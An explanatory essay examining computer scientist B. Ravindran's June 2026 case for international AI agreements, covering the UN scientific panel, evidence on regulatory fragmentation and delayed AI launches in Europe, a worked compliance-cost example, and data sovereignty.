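# B. Ravindran's case for international AI agreements, June 2026

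## What Ravindran said, and the United Nations bodies behind it

Balaraman Ravindran is a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras (IIT Madras), an engineering university in Chennai. He is the only Indian on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), a group of 40 experts that the United Nations set up to assess the evidence on artificial intelligence. In June 2026, he argued in the *Indian Express* newspaper that "international agreements and arrangements are important" and that AI should not be left to separate national laws. He believed that differing laws could slow innovation and widen the gap between the few countries that build advanced AI and the many that only use it.

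By June 2026, governments had spent several years making rules for AI country by country. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, with strict duties for high-risk uses and lighter ones for the rest. India preferred guidelines to a statute. Internationally, governments had mostly issued summit declarations, which create no legal duties, starting with the one at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), a forum for every member state, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, about two weeks after Ravindran's remarks appeared.

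### Where the remarks come from

The argument is available through summaries of the newspaper piece, most of them by companies that coach candidates for India's civil service examinations. The fullest is Ease My Prep's *An expert member of the world's first global scientific body on AI* (2026), which credits the *Indian Express* of 22 June 2026 and covers every step of the reasoning in a few bullet points. The print edition ran the piece on page 9 under a different headline, which SuperKalam, a second company, reused for its own notes, *Guardrails in AI growth to protect developing nations*.

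It is unclear whether the piece is an interview or an essay. In the online headline, an expert "explains why regulation matters", which sounds like an interview, but Ajmal IAS Academy, a third coaching firm, credits an "essay" by Ravindran.

Notes like these are fairly reliable for the outline of the argument. Ease My Prep and SuperKalam both report that he warned of fragmented national rules, feared poorer countries would become "digital colonies", and described the Panel as a scientific body rather than a political one. Other parts have less support. The comparison between AI and biological or chemical weapons appears only in Ease My Prep's notes. Exact wording is even less certain, because notes for students are condensed and a speaker's hedges tend to be cut first.

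It is also sometimes unclear whose views the sources are reporting. SuperKalam mentions "concerns" that global regulation could turn into a "non-proliferation" regime, like the nuclear one, in which a few powerful nations keep AI development to themselves, but it doesn't say who holds them. They could be Ravindran's own doubts about his proposal or an interviewer's question. Ajmal IAS Academy lists the same worry as one of four "hidden traps" for developing nations, then ends by calling for India to pass a statutory AI law similar to the European one. That call reads like the academy's advice to its students. It fits badly with Ravindran's record, since the guidelines he helped write for India rely heavily on voluntary measures.

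A long podcast conversation with Ravindran is a better guide to his thinking, though its subject is slightly different. Carnegie India, the New Delhi centre of an American think tank, published it on 19 June 2026, three days before the newspaper piece. In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, Singh and Ravindran (2026) discussed the AI summit that India had hosted in February, the spread of dangerous capabilities and the prospects for global rules. Carnegie warns of errors in the transcript, which software produced; for example, the name of one AI model they discussed is missing throughout. His answers on global rules are long enough, and consistent enough with each other, that a few garbled words matter little.

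### His research and his policy work

Ravindran's field is reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. According to his OECD profile, *Balaraman Ravindran*, he has worked in the field for more than three decades, has also done research on responsible AI, and has held visiting positions in Bangalore, in Sydney and at Google Research. He earned his doctorate at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, and is an elected fellow of the Association for the Advancement of AI, according to Careers360, an Indian education site. At IIT Madras he heads the Wadhwani School and a department, both devoted to data science and AI, as well as the Robert Bosch Centre and the Centre for Responsible AI. He still held all four posts when Warrier (2026) interviewed him in September for *'When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity...'*.

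Ravindran's policy work began in India, where he led the committee that drafted the country's AI governance guidelines, published shortly before the February summit. Nidhi Singh, the Carnegie India researcher who interviewed him for the podcast, called their approach principles-based and "techno-legal", a term for rules that technology helps to enforce. Ravindran qualified this, saying the technology "is not there yet", so the guidelines also rely on self-regulation, voluntary commitments and systems for reporting incidents. They deal as much with what he calls enablement, such as training people and providing computing power, as with restrictions.

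Ravindran chaired the Safe and Trusted AI Working Group of the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan, according to the Indian government's press office (Press Information Bureau, 2025). UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the summit the first on AI in the Global South (developing countries). Only governments and international organisations took part in the working group, and Ravindran corrected Singh when she implied that companies did too. He recalled arguments over wording and mechanisms but none over substance, and said the co-chairs agreed with him from the first day that regulation should not stifle the adoption of AI.

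The group produced a plan for the Trusted AI Commons, an open repository of AI testing tools that India is to host, and a guidance note on AI governance, which 22 countries endorsed. Ravindran's account of the note in the podcast is directly relevant to what he could have meant in the newspaper three days later. The note lists issues that any national AI policy should address and leaves the answers to each country. He told Singh that almost none of the countries that supported the note would have done so if it had been prescriptive. Besides this diplomatic reason, he thought countries differ too much in their concerns for one policy to suit them all, and he advised against anything "prescriptive at the global level".

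This at first seems to conflict with the newspaper argument. According to Ease My Prep, he wanted a globally agreed set of minimum regulations, and a regulation that every country must adopt is prescriptive, however short it is. He may have meant a few requirements that all countries accept and that each may add to, or he may have used a weaker word than the coaching company's "regulations". His phrase "agreements and arrangements" doesn't settle the question, since an arrangement can be almost anything, from a treaty to a shared website. Singh asked him whether a binding international treaty on AI safety would come in his lifetime, but his answer is missing from the transcript.

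Ravindran's June remarks show that he wanted countries to agree on something, but not whether he wanted a treaty that would legally bind the states that ratify it.

Ravindran was clearer on the podcast about which dangers concern him. He thought it a mistake to open a conversation in the Global South with existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity, when AI could improve basic health care and schooling there. He mocked the idea of opening with "there is a 0.0001 percent existential risk from AI" and, in a round of quick questions, named "existential risk" and "explainability" as the most overused terms in AI safety. His view had changed little by September, when he told Warrier that there was no "clean path from AI development to human extermination". He starts from the question of who benefits from AI and who gets left out, whereas many advocates of AI treaties start from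 extinction. The danger he includes in his case is misuse by people.

Ravindran told Singh that the companies that build AI are "not the big bad wolf in the picture", and pointed out that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA had all backed the idea of the Trusted AI Commons. He described to Warrier a division of labour in which governments supply legal guardrails and clear directions on liability, while companies develop the technology to put the guardrails into effect.

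When Singh remarked that a small number of countries and institutions control access to the most capable models, Ravindran cut in, "Two countries. Two countries." He did not name them, but he can only have meant the United States and China. He said India should try to join them if at all possible, instead of only worrying about how to negotiate fair access. He also expected governments, more than companies, to decide who gets to use such models, so a country in India's position would have to take up the matter with another government. On what a fairer arrangement would look like, he said, "I do not have a good answer for that," and added that he was "a little lost" in questions of international relations and politics.

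That admission matters because most of the claims in his newspaper argument concern trade, law and diplomacy. His expertise in reinforcement learning does not automatically make him an authority on those subjects, so the claims need their own evidence.

### The Panel

His remarks drew much of their attention because he sits on the Panel, whose history goes back to the Bletchley Park summit. Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, said in an account reported by the Indian news site ThePrint that the summit led to a 39-member advisory body, which mapped what the world needed from AI governance beyond the efforts of single nations or companies. The General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have a vote, then created the Panel by resolution 79/325, on 26 August 2025 according to IIT Madras (2026).

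Choosing the members took about half a year. There were more than 2,600 candidates, and three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel* describes the members as a mix of people with core technical expertise, people who have worked on applications, safety and infrastructure, and people from policy and ethics. In February 2026 Guterres put forward 40 names (Lennon, 2026, *AI 'moving at the speed of light' warns Guterres*), and the General Assembly appointed them for three years. The United States, which voted against the Panel, called it "significant overreach", according to Creatives Unite's *Why the world needs the UN to keep an eye on AI*.

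The Panel first met in March. Its co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also leads the International AI Safety Report, a separate review of the evidence on AI risks. When Singh asked Ravindran for one safety report that everybody should read, he recommended Bengio's, "particularly the previous version", but said he disputed much in the current one. The Panel has 40 members, and one member's opinion does not necessarily represent the views of the others.

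Members serve in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for their governments or employers. UN News (2026), reporting on the March meeting, described the Panel's assessments as independent of any government, company or institution, including the UN.

The Panel regularly assesses the latest evidence on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and publishes reports that governments can use when they make policy. For example, it can set out what researchers have found, and how sure they are, about how quickly AI systems are gaining a dangerous skill or how widely people in poorer countries use them. The Panel does not make rules or recommend treaties, and UN News (2026) describes its role as "scientific rather than regulatory".

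India's government had an interest in keeping it that way. On 19 June, the day Carnegie India published the podcast, the Panel's co-chairs took questions from member states at the UN. India's ambassador, Parvathaneni, told them that the Panel's work must stay "firmly anchored in the mandate" of resolution 79/325 (*Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*, 2026).

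Ravindran was therefore speaking for himself when he called for international agreements. He could not have been passing on a finding of the Panel in any case, because its first report came out on 1 July, nine days after the newspaper piece.

### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly also set up in 2025, deals with policy. Governments, companies, universities and civil society groups attend to "share best practices and build common approaches" (UN News, 2026). On the eve of the two-day Geneva meeting, Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) said the meeting would address how to regulate a technology that is changing faster than the rules for it. A second meeting is planned for New York in 2027.

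Information passes one way, from the Panel to the Global Dialogue. The Panel gathers evidence and publishes it in a report, and governments at the Dialogue discuss what, if anything, to do about it. In 2026 the report came out only five days before the Dialogue opened in Geneva, according to the dates in UN News (2026). Gill hoped that the Panel would act as an "early warning system" and counter both hype and fear about AI, ThePrint reported.

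Under this arrangement, scientists stay out of negotiations and governments don't have to settle scientific disputes by vote. An argument like Ravindran's, about what states should agree on, therefore belongs in the Global Dialogue, where India has a vote but he does not. A treaty would need a further step outside both bodies, in which states negotiate and then ratify a text.

### The argument in outline

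Ease My Prep sorts his reasons by stage. Some concern the development of AI, and others its deployment in places such as hospitals, schools and offices. His comparison with weapons fits neither group. Each reason supports his conclusion independently, so a reader can reject one and keep the others. The reasons also lead to rather different kinds of rules. A company that complains of conflicting laws wants countries to adopt the same rules, while a country that cannot write its own wants protection, and would gladly accept stricter rules than the company would like.

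Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. Differing national laws slow innovation and steer firms to friendly jurisdictions. Suppose that a company sells one AI product in thirty countries. If their rules differ, so that meeting one country's requirements does not meet the next one's, the company has to adapt, test and document the product many times over. This state of affairs is regulatory fragmentation. The extra work uses up money and time that could have gone into a better product, and the company may decide to launch only in places whose rules suit it. Ajmal IAS Academy draws out what this would mean for a poor country with strict rules: companies might simply refuse to operate there.

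2. Insisting that AI work stay within national borders concentrates power. The starting point is data sovereignty, the principle that a country's law governs the data produced within its borders. A government can invoke that principle to demand that all AI development take place at home. But building AI takes data centres and specialised chips, and few countries have many of either. If every country keeps its work at home, the ones that already own the infrastructure carry on much as before, and the rest have to make do with what little they have. The summaries differ slightly on who gains. For Ease My Prep it is the few nations that control the infrastructure, and for Ajmal IAS Academy the few companies rich enough to build data centres.

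3. Countries that cannot write strong rules risk becoming digital colonies, and agreed minimum rules would prevent this. Ravindran had in mind many countries in Asia and Africa that use AI systems but do not build the leading ones, and whose governments lack the capacity to frame robust regulation. A digital colony is a country that depends on foreign AI systems it can neither build, inspect nor regulate. Ajmal IAS Academy describes such a country as a "data farm", which hands over raw data and then buys back the finished products at high prices. With a set of minimum rules that all countries had agreed on, a government without specialists of its own would have some protection to rely on, and its people a better chance of sharing in the benefits.

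4. Dangerous misuse of AI calls for treaties, as weapons do. States have international treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Someone could use AI to help design the next generation of such weapons, so the same kind of instrument may be necessary for AI. The "may" is in Ease My Prep's notes, and it makes this the most tentative of his reasons.

Therefore countries need international agreements on AI, and separate national laws are not enough.

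## Do differing national AI laws slow innovation?

As Ease My Prep reports it, the first premise is that country-by-country rules can slow innovation and that they push companies to launch only in places with "friendly" rules. The claim about launches is easier to check because launches have dates. There is decent evidence that mismatched rules cost companies money, and several AI products have reached Europe late or not at all. The evidence about innovation itself is weaker, because most AI laws are too new to have had measurable effects. Part of the harm people blame on differing laws would also remain if every country adopted the same strict law.

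### Strict, duplicate and contradictory rules

According to UN News, the UN Panel counted more than 40 governance frameworks and ethical guidelines worldwide. But the cost of regulatory fragmentation to companies depends more on how the rules differ than on how many there are.

Some countries are stricter than others. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that sells a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, will have to keep technical documentation, run a quality management system and go through a conformity assessment. India has only its guidelines. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers "high-impact" systems, though the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. China regulates by type of service, and a company must pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public.

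For now, the EU is less of an outlier than its reputation suggests, because it has postponed most of the AI Act's high-risk duties. The amendment that postponed them, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, a week before they were due to start. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices. Most of the Act's transparency duties have applied since August 2026.

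If two countries' AI laws differ only in strictness, a company that meets the stricter law also meets the more lenient one. Only a company that meets just the lenient law has to do more to comply with both.

Duplicate rules make companies meet roughly the same requirement several times. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at the same companies, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an American explainer. The EU, China and South Korea all require companies to mark AI-generated content, but the details differ. Rules can also overlap within one jurisdiction. The EU's Digital Omnibus allows the European Commission to limit the AI Act where product-safety law already contains equivalent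 AI requirements.

Rules are contradictory when obeying one makes it harder to obey another. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reported an example from Matt Schruers, head of an American technology trade group. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the collection or storage of the personal information needed to do so. A company could check an identity document and delete it immediately, but it would then have little to show an inspector that the check took place.

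Hiring software is a less obvious case. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) points out that New York City requires audits to measure selection rates across demographic groups, while the EU requires attention to bias in the data without defining fairness. These rules may lead developers to build for incompatible definitions of fairness. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a driving job, and that 50 of the men and 30 of the women hold the necessary licence. A program that makes no mistakes passes 50 men and 30 women, so the women's selection rate is 60% of the men's. To equalise the rates, it would have to reject licensed men or pass unlicensed women. No program could satisfy both a law requiring equal selection rates and a law requiring it to pass all licensed applicants and no others. New York City only requires the rates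 to be measured, so for now a contradiction is only a risk.

Outright contradictions between national AI laws are probably rare, but they are the strongest argument for an international agreement, because no amount of spending on compliance will make one product legal in both countries.

### The American dispute over state laws

The United States has been having a similar argument about its state laws. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so the states have written their own. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging*, reported for the Associated Press that the states have recently turned to narrower subjects, such as how chatbots interact with children and how employers use AI.

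The federal government has spent a year trying to override state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace some state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute.

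In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI, which would have required companies to assess and manage the risk of discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case. The state gave way before any court had ruled, and in May 2026 it replaced the law with one that mostly requires companies to give notice. From January 2027 companies must tell people when an automated system plays a significant part in a decision about, for example, their job or loan, and must explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days.

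The leading bill in Congress has changed too. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described it in June as a draft that would override state laws for three years. By 19 November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, was calling for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force.

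Such a floor has the same design as the minimum rules Ravindran reportedly wants for the world, and it would do only part of what the first premise requires. It would raise the weakest state laws, but states could still differ above the floor as much as they do now. Schruers, who speaks for companies, wants one standard for all 50 states. Alan Butler, a privacy advocate on the same panel, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave the courts to resolve direct conflicts. Congress has done neither after a year of trying, and the UN's 193 member states have no common legislature that could set rules for them.

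### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and cover a single year. A company could sell an AI product in six countries, where it would earn 50, 20, 10, 5, 2 and 1 million dollars before the cost of complying with AI rules.

If each country has its own rules, and each set costs 3 million to meet, the company serves only the four largest markets because it would lose money in the other two. It earns 85 million, spends 12 million on compliance and keeps 73 million.

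Now suppose the six countries agree on common rules. The company pays 4 million once, however many countries it serves, plus 0.5 million per country for local paperwork. Even the smallest market is now worth serving, and the company keeps 81 million. If the local paperwork costs 1.5 million instead, the company drops the smallest market again, because it would spend 1.5 million to earn 1 million.

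A second company is one fifth the size and would earn 10, 4, 2, 1, 0.4 and 0.2 million in the same six countries. Its compliance costs are the same as the large company's, because the law requires the same documents from both.

| Rules | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, 3 million per country | 4 countries, keeps 73 million | 2 countries, keeps 8 million |
| Common, 4 million once plus 0.5 million per country | 6 countries, keeps 81 million | 4 countries, keeps 11 million |
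| Common, 4 million once plus 1.5 million per country | 5 countries, keeps 75.5 million | 3 countries, keeps 7.5 million |

When paperwork is cheap, the large company keeps 11% more than before and the small one 38% more. Customers in the two smallest countries can buy the large company's product for the first time, and customers in the two middle ones get a second supplier. The two largest countries already had both products, so they gain least. This supports Ravindran's view that poorer countries, which tend to be small markets for AI, have the most to gain from common rules.

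In the last row, where paperwork is more expensive, the small company serves one more country than it did under separate rules but makes less money, while the large company still makes more. A common text is therefore not enough to help small companies if every government keeps its own forms, inspectors and fees.

The example can also show how differing laws might slow innovation, not just sales. Suppose the product costs another 9 million to develop. Under separate rules the small company would keep only 8 million, so it would never start. With common rules and cheap paperwork it would keep 11 million, so it would go ahead. The large company would develop the product in every case.

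### What mismatched rules cost

The best measurement of mismatched rules comes from within one country, the United States. In *Regulatory Fragmentation*, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025) studied what happens to companies when several federal agencies oversee the same subject. They used software to sort the contents of the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, from 1994 to 2019 into 100 topics, and measured how widely each topic was spread across agencies. They then weighted the topics by the space each company gave them in its annual report to calculate a fragmentation score for each of 60,573 company-years, and compared the scores with the companies' later performance.

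Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that fragmentation hurt companies, although in theory they could have benefited by lobbying the friendliest agency or following the laxest rule. When a company's fragmentation score rose, its overheads rose and its productivity, profits and growth fell. Fragmentation also discouraged new companies from entering an industry and made small ones more likely to leave.

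Regulatory fragmentation has real but modest effects on companies. In their December 2022 draft, Kalmenovitz and colleagues reported that a one-standard-deviation rise in fragmentation was associated with extra overheads of about one cent per dollar of assets and, the following year, 4.2% slower sales growth. All the effects were much weaker when agencies wrote their documents jointly, which suggests that inconsistent rules cost companies more than duplicate ones.

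This is good support for the first premise, except that a company that dislikes a country's AI law can stay out of that country, while an American company can't avoid a federal agency that way. Differing national laws therefore also leave some customers without a product, a loss that company accounts do not record.

The figures for AI itself come from a much smaller sample. *SCITUS* (2026), which proposes a unified compliance framework for Canada, draws on data from 15 organisations, only five of them private companies. Those that dealt with each jurisdiction separately spent 192 to 256 hours assessing each AI system, for an average of four jurisdictions. They kept three to five sets of documents per system, with 60–70% of the content the same. The duplication also made them less compliant, as they missed about 15% of the requirements. The paper argues for its own framework, and 15 organisations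 are too few to generalise from, but the overlap is a useful guide to how much common rules could save. If 60–70% of each 3 million bill in the worked example were duplicated work, removing it would leave 0.9 to 1.2 million per country. The smallest market, worth 1 million, might or might not be worth entering.

For whole economies, the nearest evidence concerns data and not AI. OECD/WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025) uses a model of world trade to estimate what would happen if countries changed their rules on sending data abroad. The rules affect the model economy by changing the cost of trade and the trust of customers, who buy more when they believe that their data is safe. The main results are these:

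- If every country restricted data transfers tightly, world GDP would fall by 4.5% and exports by 8.5%.
- If rival geopolitical blocs restricted transfers only to each other, world GDP would fall by more than 1%.
- If every country abolished its rules on transfers, world GDP would fall by nearly 1%, because the loss of trust would outweigh the cheaper trade.
- If every country adopted open rules with safeguards, world GDP would rise by 1.77%, and GDP in low and lower-middle income countries by over 4%.

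The 4.5% loss that the OECD and WTO economists attribute to "full fragmentation" is weak support for Ravindran, because in that scenario every country has the same very restrictive rule. Countries also lose when they all abolish their rules, even though they again share a policy. The scenario with rival blocs comes closer to measuring the effect of differing rules, and its loss is much smaller. The model mainly supports moderate rules everywhere, which need not be identical.

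The economists describe their scenarios as hypothetical, and some of the inputs are uncertain. The estimate of trust is based on a 2022 survey that 85 businesses completed, about a third of which did not know how much the rules cost or benefited them. The answers also suggested that about half of the cost of complying with data transfer rules is fixed, so it doesn't shrink with the size of the business. This kind of cost hurt the small company in the worked example.

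### Products that arrived late or not at all

By January 2025, American companies had repeatedly delayed AI products in Europe. OpenAI had launched its video generator Sora in most of the world but not in the EU or Britain, and Fortune (2025) listed earlier delays to Google's Gemini, Meta's assistant, Microsoft's Copilot and Apple's AI features. Bill Echikson, a technology policy researcher, told Fortune that companies were holding back because they were unsure about penalties and fines. He added that it was "also possible they're making a political point about overregulation."

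The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has since counted the delays in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

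Most of the regulatory cases involved data protection law, especially its application to training on personal data. Figueiredo (2026) reported this in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* on 29 June, a week after Ravindran's remarks appeared. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. This doesn't show that the Act causes no delays, because regulators could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, after the data ended.

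The delays were often mild, and they have become rarer. The UK never had to wait for the model ranked most capable at the time. The EU waited once, when Anthropic released the web version of Claude 3 Opus there 71 days late, although developers there could build on the model from the first day. Among models publicly released in the first five months of 2026, GovAI found none that a company had delayed or withheld in either market. It did find several models that companies offered only to selected organisations, and US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a bigger obstacle for Europeans than their own regulation.

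European officials have argued that caution justifies some delay. Vera Jourová, the EU commissioner who led work on the data protection law, told CEPA, a think tank, that new technologies might arrive "one, two months, half a year later than somewhere else", but Europe wanted to be sure they did people good.

GovAI's data covers four very large companies and two rich markets. The EU is like the 20 million market in the worked example, where a company may complain and enter late but will still enter. The first premise is about markets worth 1 or 2 million, which a company may never enter, without anyone announcing a delay. A similar count for Kenya or Bangladesh would be a better test of Ravindran's claim.

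Small companies are also missing from GovAI's data, and the evidence on them is weaker. The App Association, a trade group, commissioned surveys of more than 1,000 small technology businesses in the EU, UK and United States. Jones (2025), in *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, reported that nearly 60% of the European businesses said regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44% of the American ones. The App Association campaigns against heavy regulation, and the answers are the companies' own impressions. Schruers warned that inconsistent state laws might lead some services to withdraw from states where compliance is too hard, but this was a prediction.

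Older evidence on market entry and investment comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. Rebecca Janssen and her co-authors followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law led about a third of the apps to leave, and that the number of new ones fell by half. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that venture investment in EU technology companies fell relative to investment in American ones after the law took effect. Both findings suggest that a demanding digital law can discourage new products. But the GDPR replaced differing national data protection laws with one regulation for the whole EU, so if such differences were the main obstacle to innovation, it should have helped.

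### Would common rules do better?

The GDPR is a reminder that strict laws can cause harm that people blame on differences between laws. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate that complying with the EU AI Act could make up as much as 17% of the total cost of an AI system. Even a company that sold only in the EU would pay this, and if the rest of the world copied the Act, every company would.

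Kalmenovitz and colleagues offer some evidence on the other side. They measured the volume of regulation separately from its fragmentation, and found that productivity fell as fragmentation rose but had no clear relation to volume. Sales and assets grew more slowly as either increased. The study measures volume by counting words, which is only a rough guide to strictness, but the result suggests that mismatched rules do some harm of their own.

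Identical laws might not remove the mismatch either. The UK and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet companies delayed or withheld more releases in the EU. GovAI attributes this to EU regulators enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how it applied to AI. An international agreement on the text of a law would leave enforcement and guidance to national regulators.

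Even without an agreement, companies can build one product to the strictest law and sell it everywhere. This works well enough when laws differ only in strictness. When laws duplicate each other, it saves engineering but not paperwork, and when they contradict each other, it fails. A small company that takes this approach also has to pay to meet the strictest standard, even if it sells mainly at home. The 56 regulatory cases in GovAI's data suggest that large AI companies often prefer to launch in the United States and delay release in Europe.

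Differences between laws can be useful because governments can learn from one another's mistakes. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, called the American states "laboratories of democracy", according to Keith. Colorado, for example, replaced its 2024 law after it proved too ambitious, and the other forty-nine states did not have to do the same. But the UN Panel found that governments rarely test whether existing frameworks work, which weakens this argument for differing laws. Without such tests, a government that copies a neighbour's law does not know whether it works.

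A mistake in a global rule would also be harder to correct. The EU took eight months, from November 2025 to July 2026, to postpone its deadlines, and finished just before they fell due. Postponing the same deadlines in a treaty would have needed the consent of many more governments. Fiefia thought even a three-year freeze on state laws was too long, since "three years is a lifetime in AI".

This is a reason to keep an agreement short, but not necessarily to do without one. Governments could agree on definitions, reporting formats and ways of testing, and leave the level of protection to each country. In a United Nations transcript, a speaker from the World Intellectual Property Organization compared AI laws to electrical systems. Countries have different plugs and voltages, but travellers' laptops still work because manufacturers have developed adapters and common standards. The speaker said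 making all the laws the same is "neither realistic nor entirely necessary". A short agreement of this kind would deal with duplicate rules and some contradictory ones, and it fits Ravindran's advice against anything prescriptive at the global level.

Large and small companies would also disagree about how strict a common rule should be. In the worked example, with paperwork at 0.5 million per country, the small company is better off under common rules if the one-off cost is below 7 million, and the large company is better off if it is below 12 million. Between 7 and 12 million, the large company gains from an agreement that leaves its smaller competitor worse off than under differing national laws. Support for common rules from the biggest AI companies is therefore weak evidence that the rules would help innovation.

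## Do data sovereignty rules concentrate AI in a few countries?

Ravindran's second premise, according to Ease My Prep's notes, is that if countries keep all AI development at home, power will concentrate in the few that already control the infrastructure. This is nearly the opposite of how governments usually present data sovereignty, as a defence against foreign domination. The premise is plausible for small countries, which can seldom build much from their own data alone. But AI became concentrated in the United States and China while most data could still cross borders, so sovereignty rules are unlikely to be the main cause. In a large country such as India, they might even reduce the concentration.

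### Data sovereignty, data localisation and sovereign AI

The premise is hard to judge because people use these three terms almost interchangeably. Indian experts were still discussing what AI sovereignty means and how to measure it when they met in New Delhi in December 2026, according to IANS's *Experts examine how AI sovereignty should be defined and measured in India* (2026).

Data sovereignty concerns only whose law governs the data, as Samvada World's *India's quest for digital sovereignty* explains. A government can insist on its own law and still let data leave. The EU, for example, lets companies send personal data abroad if they keep protecting it. Data localisation goes further and requires companies to store or process data inside the country. Sovereign AI means that a country has its own models and computing and can keep them running whatever foreign governments or companies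 decide.

A country can have localisation without sovereign AI. Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026) reported in *Explained* that Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, now serves Indian customers from computers in India that it rents from Amazon. An Indian bank could use Claude this way without its data leaving the country. But the model would still be American, and the US government could order Anthropic to withdraw it.

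Ravindran's premise, as Ease My Prep reports it, concerns a demand that all AI development stay within the country, which is stricter than data localisation. Under a localisation rule, a university can't send patients' scans abroad, but it can still rent foreign computers for work that involves no local data. A rule covering all AI development would prohibit that too.

### How keeping AI at home could concentrate it

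A hypothetical example shows how data sovereignty rules might concentrate AI in a few countries. A rare disease affects one person in 10,000, and developers need scans from 1,000 patients to train a reliable diagnostic program. Five countries with 2 million people each have about 200 patients apiece, so none can build the program alone, but together they can if they pool their scans and share the cost of the computers. If each country then requires its scans to stay within its borders, the project ends. India, with 1.45 billion people, would have about 145,000 patients and could still build the program under the same law.

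Computing favours large countries in a similar way. If a secure data centre costs at least $10 million a year to run, however little a country uses it, that minimum comes to $5 a person in a country of 2 million and less than one cent a person in India. India would need more than one, but it also has many more people to pay for them.

*Data hegemony*, an article on the politics of data, likewise argues that data sovereignty policies often favour larger nations with strong digital infrastructure, but it doesn't measure the effect. In the OECD and WTO estimates, poorer countries gained more than the world as a whole from open rules with safeguards, which suggests that they have more to lose from borders closed to data. But the model covers all kinds of data transfers and doesn't show what a small country would lose if it alone localised its data.

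One of the argument's two weak points is the idea that countries with plenty of infrastructure lose nothing when others keep their data. India is OpenAI's second-largest market, with 100 million users, according to the Bay Area Council Economic Institute, and an AI company can learn a good deal from how people use its products. OpenAI would have less to learn from if India kept that information at home, though the same decision by a country of 2 million would make little difference to the company.

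Countries can also sometimes pool what they learn from their data without moving the data. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the same program on its own scans and sends back only the changes to the program. A coordinator averages the changes, sends out the improved version and repeats the process. The five small countries could build their diagnostic program this way under many localisation laws. They would need computers in every hospital, and regulators might object that the changes can reveal something about the patients. Ravindran's premise therefore makes a stronger case against a ban on all development abroad than against localisation.

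### Where the computing and the models are

Ravindran's claim that "two countries" control the most capable models was roughly right. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its database of AI supercomputers and China about 15%, though the database covered only a fraction of the world's total. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. These shares will have changed since. Germany's foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, said at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that companies in only two major countries held most of the world's AI patents, according to IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026).

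ISAS (2026), a South Asia research institute in Singapore, attributes the lead of American and Chinese firms to their control of data, capital, talent and research. A small country that let data cross its borders freely would still be short of capital, talent and research.

It also matters who owns the computers, as Malaysia's experience shows. Malaysia approved more than 140 billion ringgit (about $34.5 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing between 2021 and 2025, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia must go beyond mere AI adoption, develop technological solutions* (2026). But having infrastructure on its soil is not enough to put the country on its way to becoming an AI power.

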